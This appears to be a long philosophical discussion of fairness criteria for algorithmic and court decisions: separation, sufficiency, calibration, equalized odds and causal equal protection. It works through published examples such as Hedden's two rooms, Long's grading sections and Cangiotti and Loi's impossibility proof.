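E stands for the expected value, or average. If U is 1 for people who receive a benefit and 0 for everyone else, the expected outcome is the chance of receiving it. Chouldechova shows that when a procedure assigns either a short or a long penalty, the gap between two groups' expected penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of receiving the long one. If a conviction brings five years in prison, and the court convicts 10 percent of innocent men and 2.9 percent of innocent women, an innocent man's expected time in prison is about four months longer than an innocent woman's.

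Loi and colleagues present the principle as a necessary condition of fairness, possibly one among others. A procedure can satisfy it and still produce a lot of injustice, as a lottery does when it gives many people what they do not deserve. They call every difference in outcome between equally deserving people unjust, but they call a procedure unfair only if such differences tend to favor one socially important group over another. A court's procedure may still be fair if innocent people born on odd dates win acquittal slightly more often because birth dates happen to correlate with something the court relies on, but it is unfair if innocent white people win acquittal slightly more often.

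The principle compares averages, so it is weaker than it may sound. Castro and Loi point out in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates across groups do not give each individual the same chance, which is what John Broome's account of fairness requires. Averages can also hide differences in the size of outcomes. Suppose offenders in two groups are equally guilty, but everyone in one group serves two years, while in the other, half go free and half serve four years. The expected sentence is two years in both groups. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) uses a stricter version of the principle, which requires the whole distribution of outcomes to be the same for equally deserving people.

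Separation and sufficiency both follow from the formula by substitution. If the true label is what justifies unequal treatment and the decision is the benefit, the formula becomes E(D | g, y) = E(D | g′, y), which is separation. If the decision is what justifies unequal treatment and the true label is the benefit, it becomes E(Y | g, d) = E(Y | g′, d), which is sufficiency. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) adds other cases, including one in which only deserving people's chances matter. For example, a bank might owe equal chances to applicants who would repay a loan but not to those who would default.

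| What justifies inequality (J) | What people gain or lose (U) | What fair equality of chances requires |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Decision | Separation |
| Decision | True label | Sufficiency |
| Nothing | Decision | The same share of each group receives the benefit |
| True label, with only the deserving counted | Decision | Equal chances for deserving people |

Loi and colleagues illustrate separation with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume that the money should go to all the children who would otherwise leave early and to nobody else. The cash is the benefit, and a child merits it if she would otherwise leave. Children who would leave should therefore have the same chance of receiving the money whatever their race.

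Loi and colleagues admit that the result can look wrong. Suppose, using the same figures as for the defendants, that a third of Black children and an eighth of white children would leave school early, and that the city's model selects 75 percent of those who would leave and 10 percent of those who would stay. Of the children who receive cash, 79 percent of the Black children and 52 percent of the white children need it. Of those who receive nothing, 12 percent of the Black children and 4 percent of the white children will leave school. The city therefore appears more generous to white families. But a Black child who needs the money has the same chance of getting it as a white child who needs it, and if the money is for need, that seems the right comparison. Loi and colleagues say only that any choice between the criteria has some counterintuitive result.

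Loi and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After clients have practiced for ten hours, the company recommends racing only to those who seem likely enough to avoid a fatal crash. Loi and colleagues assume that clients whom the company advises to race deserve to survive, and that those who race despite a warning have no comparable claim. They base this loosely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why warnings matter. Survival is then the benefit, and the recommendation justifies unequal chances of it, so clients who receive the same recommendation should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

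Loi and colleagues concede that they chose this moral theory so that it would support sufficiency. The theory also fits poorly with the idea of an imperfect procedure, in which a person's merit exists before the procedure begins, because here the company creates the client's claim by advising her. Still, their verdict is plausible simply because clients rely on the recommendation, and if "safe to race" meant a much higher risk of death for women than for men, it would mislead the women. Sufficiency seems to suit cases like this one, in which the procedure gives people information or sets the price they pay. Loi and colleagues cite insurance, where sufficiency would mean that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims. If the company instead barred some clients from the track, and driving was what they wanted, the benefit would be permission to race and the merit would be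 the ability to race safely. The principle would then require separation, even if the company used the same risk estimates.

### Does intuition support the principle?

Loi and colleagues defend the principle partly by its fit with cases like these and partly by a direct intuition, rather than deriving it from a deeper theory. Suppose that courts convict 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent white men, or that welfare reaches 80 percent of needy boys and 70 percent of needy girls. Loi and colleagues hold that both gaps are unfair unless something outweighs them, even if race or sex did not cause the gap, provided that the real cause is reliably correlated with race or sex.

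The judgment about the gap seems right. An innocent Black man in the example runs an extra risk that nothing he has done justifies. An individual with a similar complaint is harder to find when separation holds and sufficiency fails. A woman wrongly convicted by the court in the table can point out that nearly half of all convicted women are innocent. But that share depends on whom else the prosecutors charged, which had no effect on her own risk of being wrongly convicted.

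Sufficiency matters more to people who have to act on a verdict or a score. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if the same score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. This is a good reason for calibrated scores, and the philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration, rather than equal error rates, as a requirement of fairness. But in the grading example, calibration does little to protect a Buddhist student who has written an excellent paper.

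The claim that causes do not matter is more doubtful. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe two cases with identical statistics on race, scores and repayment. In the first, the score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that only stands in for race, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the score uses only the applicant's wealth, which differs by race and directly affects whether she can repay. Many people would call the first score racial profiling but hesitate to say the same of the second. The two scores are equally fair under fair equality of chances, because applicants who would repay have the same chances in both cases. Hardt and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate a procedure but do not by themselves prove it unfair.

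An example from the philosopher Beigang raises the same difficulty. A grader is worse at judging young students' papers, and one religious group has more young students than another. Suppose that among papers that deserve an A, the grader gives an A to 90 percent of those by older students and 60 percent of those by younger ones. If younger students wrote 80 percent of the deserving papers in the group with more young students and 20 percent in the other, a deserving paper has a 66 percent chance of an A in the former and an 84 percent chance in the latter. But no student would have done better by belonging to the other religion at the same age. Loi and colleagues answer that the grader is still unfair to the group with more young students if the age difference is a lasting feature of the society.

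That answer is reasonable if the concern is that disadvantages pile up in certain groups, since losing a place at college harms the group as much whatever the reason for the loss. But then the principle protects groups, and Loi and colleagues say they offer no foundational argument for why inequality between groups matters as such. The birthday example shows that the argument is incomplete, because an innocent man whose risk is ten points higher because of his date of birth is no better off than one whose risk is ten points higher because of his race. The intuition therefore supports counting a gap between groups as a real harm better than it supports calling every such gap unfair.

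### Equalizing chances with group thresholds

A decision-maker who wants separation can often get it without building a new scoring system. Hardt and colleagues keep the existing score and change the cutoff for each group, using data on how scores relate to the true label. They call separation "equalized odds" and also propose a weaker criterion, "equal opportunity", which requires equal chances only among people with the favorable label, such as borrowers who would repay.

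In the example of the employer with two equally able groups, an applicant needed a score of about 122 in the group with the precise test and 140 in the group with the noisy one. If the employer lowers the noisy group's cutoff to about 107, a person of merit 130 passes 94 percent of the time in both groups. But a person of merit 110, who ought to fail, then passes 59 percent of the time in the noisy group, compared with 0.7 percent in the precise one. No single cutoff for the noisy group can match the precise group's pass rates at both levels of merit, because the noisy test does not distinguish these applicants well enough.

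A lower cutoff for the noisy group also means that people with equal estimates are treated differently. The new cutoff corresponds to an estimated merit of about 103, so an applicant from the noisy group with an estimate of 105 gets the job, while one from the precise group with an estimate of 119 does not. Anyone who thinks fairness compares people with equal scores will object to this.

The employer can also equalize the chances of unqualified applicants across the two groups, but only by giving up some of its information about the group with more precise scores, as in Patty and Penn's example of clear and unclear test results. It could add random errors to that group's scores until they were as noisy as the other group's, but then people of merit 130 would pass only 25 percent of the time in either group. Hardt and colleagues use a method that loses less information. Where necessary, they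 set two cutoffs for a group, accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one and choose at random among the people in between. Even with this method, equalizing the chances means that the employer can distinguish deserving from undeserving applicants in every group only as well as it can in the group whose scores predict merit worst.

They estimated how much each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with borrowers divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A borrower counted as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Lending was profitable if a borrower had at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. With a single cutoff for everyone, among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers. Under each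 rule, the lender earned the following share of its maximum possible profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for all groups | 99.3% |
| Equal chances for people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates for all groups | 69.8% |

Separation cost this lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from predicting white borrowers' behavior more accurately. Hardt and colleagues note that separation also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every group. The exact percentages depend on the data and on counting a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a particular new loan. The reason for the extra cost would still apply elsewhere.

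Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear the cost of poor predictions. When a lender uses a single cutoff and rejects reliable borrowers from a small group, it loses little and has little reason to learn more about that group. Under separation or equal opportunity, poor predictions about the group reduce the lender's profits, and it can recover some of the loss by collecting better data. The incentive is probably weaker for a court, because defendants and the public bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

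Adding noise to one group's scores is what philosophers call leveling down, or reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that most of the people affected might reasonably see this as a loss of fairness. There are also other ways than equality to distribute chances among equally deserving people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists alternatives that would maximize the expected outcome of the worst-off group, give that group's interests extra weight, or guarantee everyone a minimum. Loi and colleagues themselves suggest exploring the version that puts the worst-off group first. That version would give the employer a reason to lower the noisy group's cutoff, which helps able people in that group, but no reason to add noise to anyone's scores.

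## What are the objections to comparing error rates among the equally deserving?

In a criminal court, fair equality of chances means that innocent people in different groups run the same risk of conviction. Several philosophers and statisticians think this is the wrong comparison. They describe procedures that seem fair even though equally deserving people in two groups face unequal error rates. They also describe a racist jury whose error rates are the same for both groups.

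### Two rooms

In Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), each person holds a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm predicts how the coin will land. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi adapt this example to crime in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). Each person has an objective chance of committing a crime, an algorithm detects that chance exactly, and a court convicts everyone whose chance is above 0.5. Forty people go into two rooms at random. In the first room, ten people have a chance of 0.9 and ten have 0.1. In the second, ten have 0.6 and ten have 0.4. If people offend exactly as often as their chances suggest, the court gets these results.

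| | Guilty, convicted | Innocent, convicted | Guilty, acquitted | Innocent, acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second room | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each room has ten innocent people, so the base rates are equal. The court convicts one of the innocent people in the first room and four in the second. But the algorithm ignores the rooms, so anyone who swapped rooms would keep the same score and verdict. Hedden concludes that an algorithm can have unequal error rates without being unfair to people because of their group. He lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness and shows that all except calibration can fail at once in an example like this.

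The gap has a simple source. Among people with a calibrated score of r, a share 1 − r is innocent. A group's false positive rate is therefore the sum of 1 − r over everyone above the cutoff, divided by the sum of 1 − r over the whole group:

- First room: (10 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) = 1/10.
- Second room: (10 × 0.4) / (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6) = 4/10.

A group's error rate depends on how scores vary within the group as well as on the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. If a court is harsher on one group, this shows in how it treats people near the cutoff, but an error rate averages over everybody, including people far from it. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, it is hard to tell whether a gap in error rates comes from discrimination or from that difference in risk.

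This is a good reason not to treat a gap as proof of prejudice, but whether the gap is harmless depends on why the scores vary. In Hedden's example there is nothing more to learn about a person with a chance of 0.6, whereas a defendant either committed the crime or did not. If an innocent defendant looks 60 percent likely to be guilty, the evidence is at fault. The employer's noisy test similarly pulled able people's estimates toward the group average. A group can resemble the second room because courts gather poor evidence about its members, and innocent members could then fairly complain that better evidence would have cleared them.

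In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a related reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but predictions about a person nearly always rest on data about other people. Hertweck and her co-authors accept Hedden's example but deny that it covers predictions based on data about others, for which equal error rates might still be necessary.

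Hedden's paper already answers part of this. If borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random, a calibrated algorithm that predicts, for example, loan defaults may have different error rates in the two rooms, whatever features it uses, but nobody is worse off for being in one room rather than the other. So the source of the data seems to matter less than the random assignment. Hedden grants that race and sex, unlike rooms, influence people's features and behavior and have been grounds for oppression, but he replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is true of a criterion meant for any two groups, but Loi and colleagues apply theirs only to socially important groups, and the people assigned to a room are not such a group.

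### A student who wants to change sections

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes the objection from the point of view of someone who suffers an error. In his example, a fallible grader marks papers from two sections of a course.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| A papers that get a B | 2 (10%) | 4 (40%) |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
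| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| B grades that are correct | 80% | 80% |

Filbert wrote an A paper in Section 2 and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the grader would have treated his paper the same way there. Long then argues more generally that if a higher error rate gives a group's members no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, they have no complaint of unfairness based on that rate. He adds that if no member has such a complaint, the unequal rates alone do not make the procedure unfair.

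Long is right that Filbert would have received the same B in the other section. Moving him would have left Section 1 with three wrong Bs among 21 A papers and Section 2 with three among nine. Long's explanation is less convincing. He puts Filbert's risk at 20 percent in either section because a fifth of the Bs are wrong, but Filbert is complaining about the chance that an A paper gets a B. The grades are also not equally reliable overall. By Long's figures, 90 percent of the As in Section 1 are correct, compared with only 60 percent in Section 2.

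The complaint fails because Filbert's section had no effect on his grade. A grader who ignores sections can still produce such different results for A papers, but only if the A papers in Section 2 looked more like B papers. If this was a coincidence, Filbert was unlucky. But if the students in Section 2 were writing in a second language and the grader mistook unusual phrasing for weak argument, Filbert could reasonably say that he would have received his A if he had a different first language. Long's argument does not rule out this complaint, because Filbert would then have a reason to prefer belonging to the other group.

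Long also tries to explain why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose a caving trip is dangerous for people over six feet tall. If the organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, and must leave out 30 of them, the fair method is a lottery that gives each person the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. Long thinks people wrongly apply this intuition when the organizer has to guess heights. The organizer cannot run such a lottery among the short people without knowing who they are, and Long sees no way to equalize their odds except to use different cutoffs for men and women, which increases the total harm from errors.

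This shows that equalizing chances has greater drawbacks under uncertainty, but it may still be worth doing. Using different cutoffs is one method. An organizer who finds that short men miss out more often than short women can also measure people more carefully.

### One rule in two counties

Religion, unlike the rooms and sections, has social importance. The earlier example about young students and religion comes from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), and Di Bello and colleagues adapt it to courts. Suppose courts count youth as evidence of violent crime, and convict 20 percent of innocent young defendants and 5 percent of innocent older ones. In one county, young people make up 80 percent of innocent Christian defendants and 20 percent of innocent Muslim defendants. Innocent Christians there face an average conviction risk of 17 percent, and innocent Muslims face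 8 percent. In the next county, the Muslim defendants are younger and the figures are reversed.

If unequal error rates are unfair, the same rule is unfair to Christians in one county and to Muslims in the other. Di Bello and colleagues find this counterintuitive because the system cannot be biased against both. A rule can burden different groups in different places without contradiction, but "biased" does seem the wrong word. An innocent 20-year-old faces a 20 percent risk of error whatever her religion, so any complaint she has would be about the use of her age.

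Beigang proposes comparing people who are otherwise alike, which statisticians call matching. If we compare young Christians with young Muslims, and older Christians with older Muslims, the gap disappears. In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), he argues that separation and sufficiency no longer conflict when modified in this way. Deciding what to match on is difficult. Matching on age looks harmless here, but matching on income could hide a real injustice if employers discriminate against a group and courts then treat poverty as a sign of guilt.

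### The case for comparing people with equal scores

Those who reject equal error rates usually propose calibration instead. Long derives it from the choice of a cutoff. Let a be the loss from detaining someone who should go free, and b the loss from releasing someone who should be detained. A judge minimizing expected losses should detain a person when the probability that detention is right exceeds a / (a + b). If wrongful detention is nine times as bad as wrongful release, the cutoff is 90 percent. Everyone should face the same cutoff where the harms are the same, but Long allows different cutoffs for different groups if errors harm their members differently, and he thinks pretrial detention may well do more harm to Black defendants.

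Miscalibrated scores break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants, and a judge detains everyone with an 8. The judge then accepts a 40 percent chance of wrongly detaining a Black defendant but only a 20 percent chance for a white one. Hedden similarly says that when the same score is different evidence for different groups, relying on it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. This is a strong argument against miscalibrated scores. But Long and Hedden agree that calibration does not guarantee fairness, because a calibrated score may be needlessly inaccurate, or someone may have chosen it to make a group worse off.

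Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, makes equal predictive values the only formal test of whether a procedure discriminates. He points out that a false positive rate is a rate among people who lack the property, while decision-makers use predictions because they do not know who those people are. A sound estimate of someone's risk of misclassification should use all the available information, including how the procedure has classified them. If predictive values are equal while base rates differ, sound prediction produces unequal error rates. Hinsch still cares about these inequalities, but as a matter of distributive justice, for instance because they affect how many women reach senior management.

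Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger should use the false positive rate to work out his risk of being stopped. The security staff cannot be sure he is telling the truth, so they arrive at a different figure. Hinsch denies that people must always act on what others know about themselves, and he is surely right that staff should not wave through everyone who claims to be harmless. But choosing whom to search is a different decision from choosing a scanner. An airport can send volunteers without bombs through a scanner to find out how often it flags innocent men and how often it flags innocent women. It can use those rates without knowing whether any particular traveler is innocent.

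Hedden's rooms also fail Hinsch's test, since 90 percent of convictions are correct in the first room and only 60 percent in the second. If the example refutes equal error rates, it refutes equal predictive values as well. It doesn't refute calibration of the underlying scores, but a jury returns a verdict without giving a score. Hinsch's test is also too easy to pass. The grader who gave Bs to 100 of the 102 Buddhist students with A papers passed it, because the predictive values were equal for both religions. Hinsch could still call that grader too inaccurate, or the results unjust, but a Buddhist student would have good reason to call the grading unequal treatment.

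In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen attacks the same view with an example about hiring. Of 500 male applicants, 180 are qualified. Of 500 female applicants, only 20 are, because past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience. Among both men and women, the hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones.

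| | Judged qualified | Of these, actually qualified | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 194 | 162 | 84% |
| Women | 66 | 18 | 27% |

Researchers often test for bias by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find no bias here, since changing an applicant's sex would change no decision. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is unbiased, even though an approved woman is much less likely to be qualified than an approved man. To match the men's predictive value while still approving 18 qualified women, the committee would have to approve only three or four unqualified women instead of 48. If it cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified women that well, it will have to hold women to a stricter standard and reject more of the qualified ones. If unequal predictive values are not unfair in hiring, and nothing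 relevant distinguishes hiring from sentencing, they are not unfair in sentencing either.

His opponents could answer that a criminal sentence differs from a job offer, and Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he only places the burden of proof on them. He is also cautious about what should replace calibration, and in a later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness. His example cannot settle this, because the committee both has equal error rates and ignores sex, and either fact might explain why it seems fair.

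### What a calibrated score means for one person

The usual argument for calibration is that a score should "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that calibration by race or sex cannot ensure this, since every person belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman aged 20. The share of people with that score who turn out to have the predicted outcome depends on which of her groups we look at.

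| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Calibration by race suggests that Emily's score of 8 means the same as a Black man's 8, but the figures for women suggest that it does not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency gives her own probability. Calibrating scores for more and narrower groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because we could define a group made up entirely of any other predictor's mistakes.

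Hu argues that calibration has no special claim to protect individuals, not that it is worthless. A judge would still be wise to distrust scores that exaggerate the risk of Black defendants. Hu makes the same argument about group statistics generally, which include error rates. The 40 percent error rate for A papers in Section 2, for example, was not Filbert's own chance of a B, which depended on his paper. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) instead weakens calibration to a criterion that can hold alongside equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

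### A biased jury with equal error rates

Equal error rates can also conceal discrimination. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence. The prosecutors are also biased, charging Black suspects even when the evidence is weak but white suspects only when it is substantial.

Suppose the police have 200 innocent and 100 guilty suspects of each race. The evidence is weak against half the innocent suspects and a quarter of the guilty ones, and even this jury acquits everyone in the weak cases. In the other cases, it convicts 10 percent of innocent white defendants and 20 percent of innocent Black defendants, along with 60 percent of guilty white defendants and 80 percent of guilty Black defendants.

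| | Suspects | Charged | Convicted | Share of defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, white | 200 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Innocent, Black | 200 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Guilty, white | 100 | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Guilty, Black | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The court's error rates are the same for both races even though the jury is prejudiced against Black defendants. Weak cases against innocent Black people, which should never have come to trial, offset that prejudice by lowering the rate at which the jury convicts innocent Black defendants. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes the same mechanism in risk prediction, where arresting more innocent people and classifying them as low risk lowers the false positive rate.

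Part of the problem is that the comparison starts with defendants rather than suspects. Among innocent suspects, the risk of conviction is 5 percent for white people and 10 percent for Black people. A comparison of error rates should therefore include the earlier decisions about whom to arrest and charge. But including them does not fully answer the objection, because a jury that demands less proof against Black defendants wrongs them even if some other difference makes the overall error rates equal. Loi and colleagues can accept this, since they do not claim that equal chances are enough for fairness.

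### Causal equal protection

Error rates can differ when nobody's group affects the decision, as in the rooms, the sections and the two counties, and they can be equal when race does affect it, as with the biased jury. Di Bello and colleagues therefore propose a principle called causal equal protection, under which a person's race, sex or other socially important trait should not change her risk of a mistaken verdict, except by changing whether she is guilty.

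For the conviction (U = 0) of innocent defendants (J = 1) in groups g and g′, separation requires

P(U = 0 | G = g, J = 1) = P(U = 0 | G = g′, J = 1).

Causal equal protection requires

P(U = 0 | do(G = g), do(J = 1)) = P(U = 0 | do(G = g′), do(J = 1)).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and applies to a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The first formula selects innocent people who already belong to group g, and so also picks up whatever else tends to be true of them. To calculate do(G = g), we set the group to g, erase every arrow that leads into it, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Then only the effects of belonging to the group can make a difference. If Christians in one county are young because of past migration, selecting Christians selects young people, but setting someone's religion to Christian does not make her younger,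 so her risk of conviction stays the same.

The other part, do(J = 1), sets everyone to innocent, which removes any influence that runs through guilt. Suppose discrimination makes a group poorer and poverty leads some of its members to steal. If a court convicts them on fingerprint evidence, their group has influenced the verdict only through what they did. Di Bello and colleagues regard this as an injustice in society and not in the trial. They would object if the court treated poverty itself as evidence of guilt, as happens with some kinds of profile evidence, because innocent poor people would then face a higher risk of conviction.

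The principle fits the cases better than either kind of statistical parity does.

| Case | Equal error rates? | Equal predictive values? | Causal equal protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedden's rooms | No | No | Yes |
| Long's sections | Not for A papers | Only for B grades | Yes |
| Age and religion | No | Depends on the figures | Yes |
| Biased jury | Yes | No | No |
| Lippert-Rasmussen's committee | Yes | No | Yes |

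The causal principle also keeps much of the appeal of equal chances. If belonging to a group makes an employer's test noisier, an able applicant's chance of passing depends on her group even though her ability does not, which violates the principle. It differs from fair equality of chances on groups that are merely correlated with whatever causes the errors. Loi co-wrote both proposals, and the earlier one treated a lasting correlation with religion as enough for unfairness. The causal principle better explains what an individual can complain about. Error rates still show how much mistakes affect a group, which matters if its members live and work together and share the consequences.

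### Cases the causal principle leaves in doubt

Di Bello and colleagues describe witnesses who always tell the truth but will testify only against Black people. They call the resulting verdicts racially biased, which seems right. But the verdicts still satisfy the formula, because truthful witnesses never accuse an innocent person of either race. The bias appears only among guilty defendants, who escape conviction more often if they are white. The principle therefore needs a second equation, with do(J = 0), to cover wrongful acquittals.

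Ordinary descriptions of a culprit are harder to accommodate. If a witness truthfully reports seeing a Black man at the scene, innocent Black men run a risk that innocent white men do not. Di Bello and colleagues think that courts may use such testimony, and that their principle permits it, because a description incriminates someone only through the facts of the crime. In their graph, race affects whether someone matches the description only through guilt. But if we hold a man's innocence fixed and change his race, whether he matches changes too, so the formula appears to forbid evidence that nearly everyone accepts. Averaging over many crimes might help, since other witnesses describe white culprits, but nothing ensures that the risks would balance.

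The principle concerns the total influence of a trait, so opposite influences can cancel. Suppose that, because of segregation, Black people live closer to high-crime areas, and witnesses therefore see innocent Black people near crime scenes more often. Di Bello and colleagues would let a court give eyewitness testimony less weight when the defendant is Black, until the overall risks are equal. The court would then be explicitly using race to make the risks fair. This would also benefit Black defendants who live far from any high-crime area, while those who live next to one might still face an above-average risk.

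All of this assumes that race can be a cause of the required kind. Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, among others, question whether race or sex can appear as a single point in a causal graph. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and what they earn, and it is unclear what would stay fixed if we imagined changing it. Di Bello and colleagues suggest representing race by the strength of the arrows between other variables, such as the link between guilt and evidence, but they leave the details to later work.

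## Can an imperfect procedure be fair to every deserving person?

Causal equal protection shields innocent people from the effects of race or sex on a verdict. It does not protect a defendant who is convicted because a witness honestly mistook her for someone else, though she deserves acquittal as much as any other innocent person. A stricter principle would give equally deserving people the same chance of each outcome, whatever else distinguishes them. Cangiotti and Loi prove that if the evidence determines a court's verdicts and some of those verdicts are wrong, the court can follow this principle only by giving everybody the same verdict.

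### The proof

Their definition of group fairness applies fair equality of chances to convictions. For any two groups G1 and G2, it requires

P(U = 0 | J = 0, G1) = P(U = 0 | J = 0, G2) and

P(U = 0 | J = 1, G1) = P(U = 0 | J = 1, G2).

The first equation gives guilty people in both groups the same chance of conviction, and the second does the same for innocent people. (The second line of the printed definition has a slip. It equates the innocent and guilty members of G1, which would forbid a court to convict the guilty more often.) A procedure is absolutely group-fair if both equations hold for every morally arbitrary group, and Cangiotti and Loi count every feature other than merit as arbitrary. The proof has four steps:

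1. If the procedure is deterministic, the court acquits everyone with X = 1 and convicts everyone with X = 0.
2. An innocent person with X = 1 therefore has a chance of acquittal of 1, and an innocent person with X = 0 has a chance of 0. The same is true of guilty people.
3. X is not merit, so the people with X = 1 and the people with X = 0 are two morally arbitrary groups.
4. If the court convicts some innocent people and acquits others, equally innocent people in these two groups have unequal chances. If it convicts some guilty people and acquits others, equally guilty people do.

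In the example with 10,000 defendants, 6,750 of the innocent people have X = 1 and 750 have X = 0. The 10 percent false positive rate is an average over these innocent people, each of whom has a chance of conviction of either 0 or 1.

To check that they have covered every case, Cangiotti and Loi plot each possible procedure as a point in a square. The horizontal coordinate, h, is the chance that the court convicts a guilty defendant, and the vertical coordinate, k, is the chance that it convicts an innocent one. The court in the example is at h = 0.75 and k = 0.10. The proof sets aside the points above the diagonal, where the court is more likely to convict an innocent defendant than a guilty one. The remaining triangle has three corners, three edges and an interior.

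| Place in the triangle | h | k | Do equally deserving people have equal chances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect court | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Everyone convicted | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Everyone acquitted | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Right edge | 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Only the guilty |
| Bottom edge | Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Only the innocent |
| Diagonal | Same as k | Between 0 and 1 | Only if chance decides the verdict |
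| Interior | Greater than k | Less than h | Not if the evidence settles the verdict |

A coin toss lies on the diagonal, and the first step of the proof doesn't apply to it because nothing about the defendant determines the verdict before the coin lands. But a lottery is a terrible way to decide verdicts. If the court in the example drew lots and convicted the same total number of people, it would on average convict 1,969 innocent people instead of 750, and 656 guilty people instead of 1,875.

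A court can't solve this problem by adding randomness after it hears the evidence. For all innocent people to face the same risk, the probability of conviction must be the same for every body of evidence that an innocent person might present. For all guilty people to face the same risk, it must also be the same for every body of evidence that a guilty person might present. If an innocent person and a guilty person could present the same evidence, the two probabilities must be equal, which puts the court back on the diagonal, where it convicts innocent and guilty people at the same rate.

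The proof's scope depends on where we say the procedure begins. In the earlier example, the employer's precise test passed 94 percent of applicants with merit 130. If giving the test is part of the procedure and its errors are pure chance, each of these applicants starts with the same 94 percent chance, and the employer still passes very few people of merit 110. If the procedure begins with the finished scores, the same applicants have chances of 0 or 1. Cangiotti and Loi similarly count a coin toss as deterministic if the description of its starting state includes whatever makes the coin land heads. The result therefore seems most troubling where errors come from something lasting about a person or their situation. An innocent man who lives alone will lack an alibi for most crimes, so he runs a higher risk than an innocent man with a large family from the moment the police start looking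 for a suspect.

### Is evidence an arbitrary trait?

The third step is the easiest to question. In any reasonable court, people with X = 1 are more likely to be innocent than people with X = 0, so it seems odd to call X arbitrary. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also be correlated with guilt, yet most people would find it unfair to convict someone for being a man. They leave it to critics to explain how X differs from sex.

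Part of the answer is that good evidence, such as a burglar's fingerprints, comes from the crime, unlike his sex. But this doesn't help the innocent defendant whom the witness misidentified. Innocent people all have the same merit, so differences in the evidence against them can't reflect differences in merit. Cangiotti and Loi seem right that the resulting difference in verdicts is undeserved. It is less clear whether the convicted person also has a complaint against the court, because the court may have had no better way to separate innocent from guilty people.

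Cangiotti and Loi favor solving this problem by protecting fewer groups. If sex is the only morally arbitrary trait that matters, the court in the example is fair, since its error rates are the same for men and women. Loi and colleagues take this approach with fair equality of chances. But then a theory of what people deserve is no longer enough to determine what fairness requires. Such a theory implies that neither sex nor date of birth justifies a conviction, but it cannot explain why an inequality between the sexes is worse than one between people born on odd and even dates. Cangiotti and Loi regard the proof as a reason to develop a separate theory of which groups matter. They also mention the more radical option of giving up group fairness and minimizing injustice, regardless of who suffers from the remaining errors.

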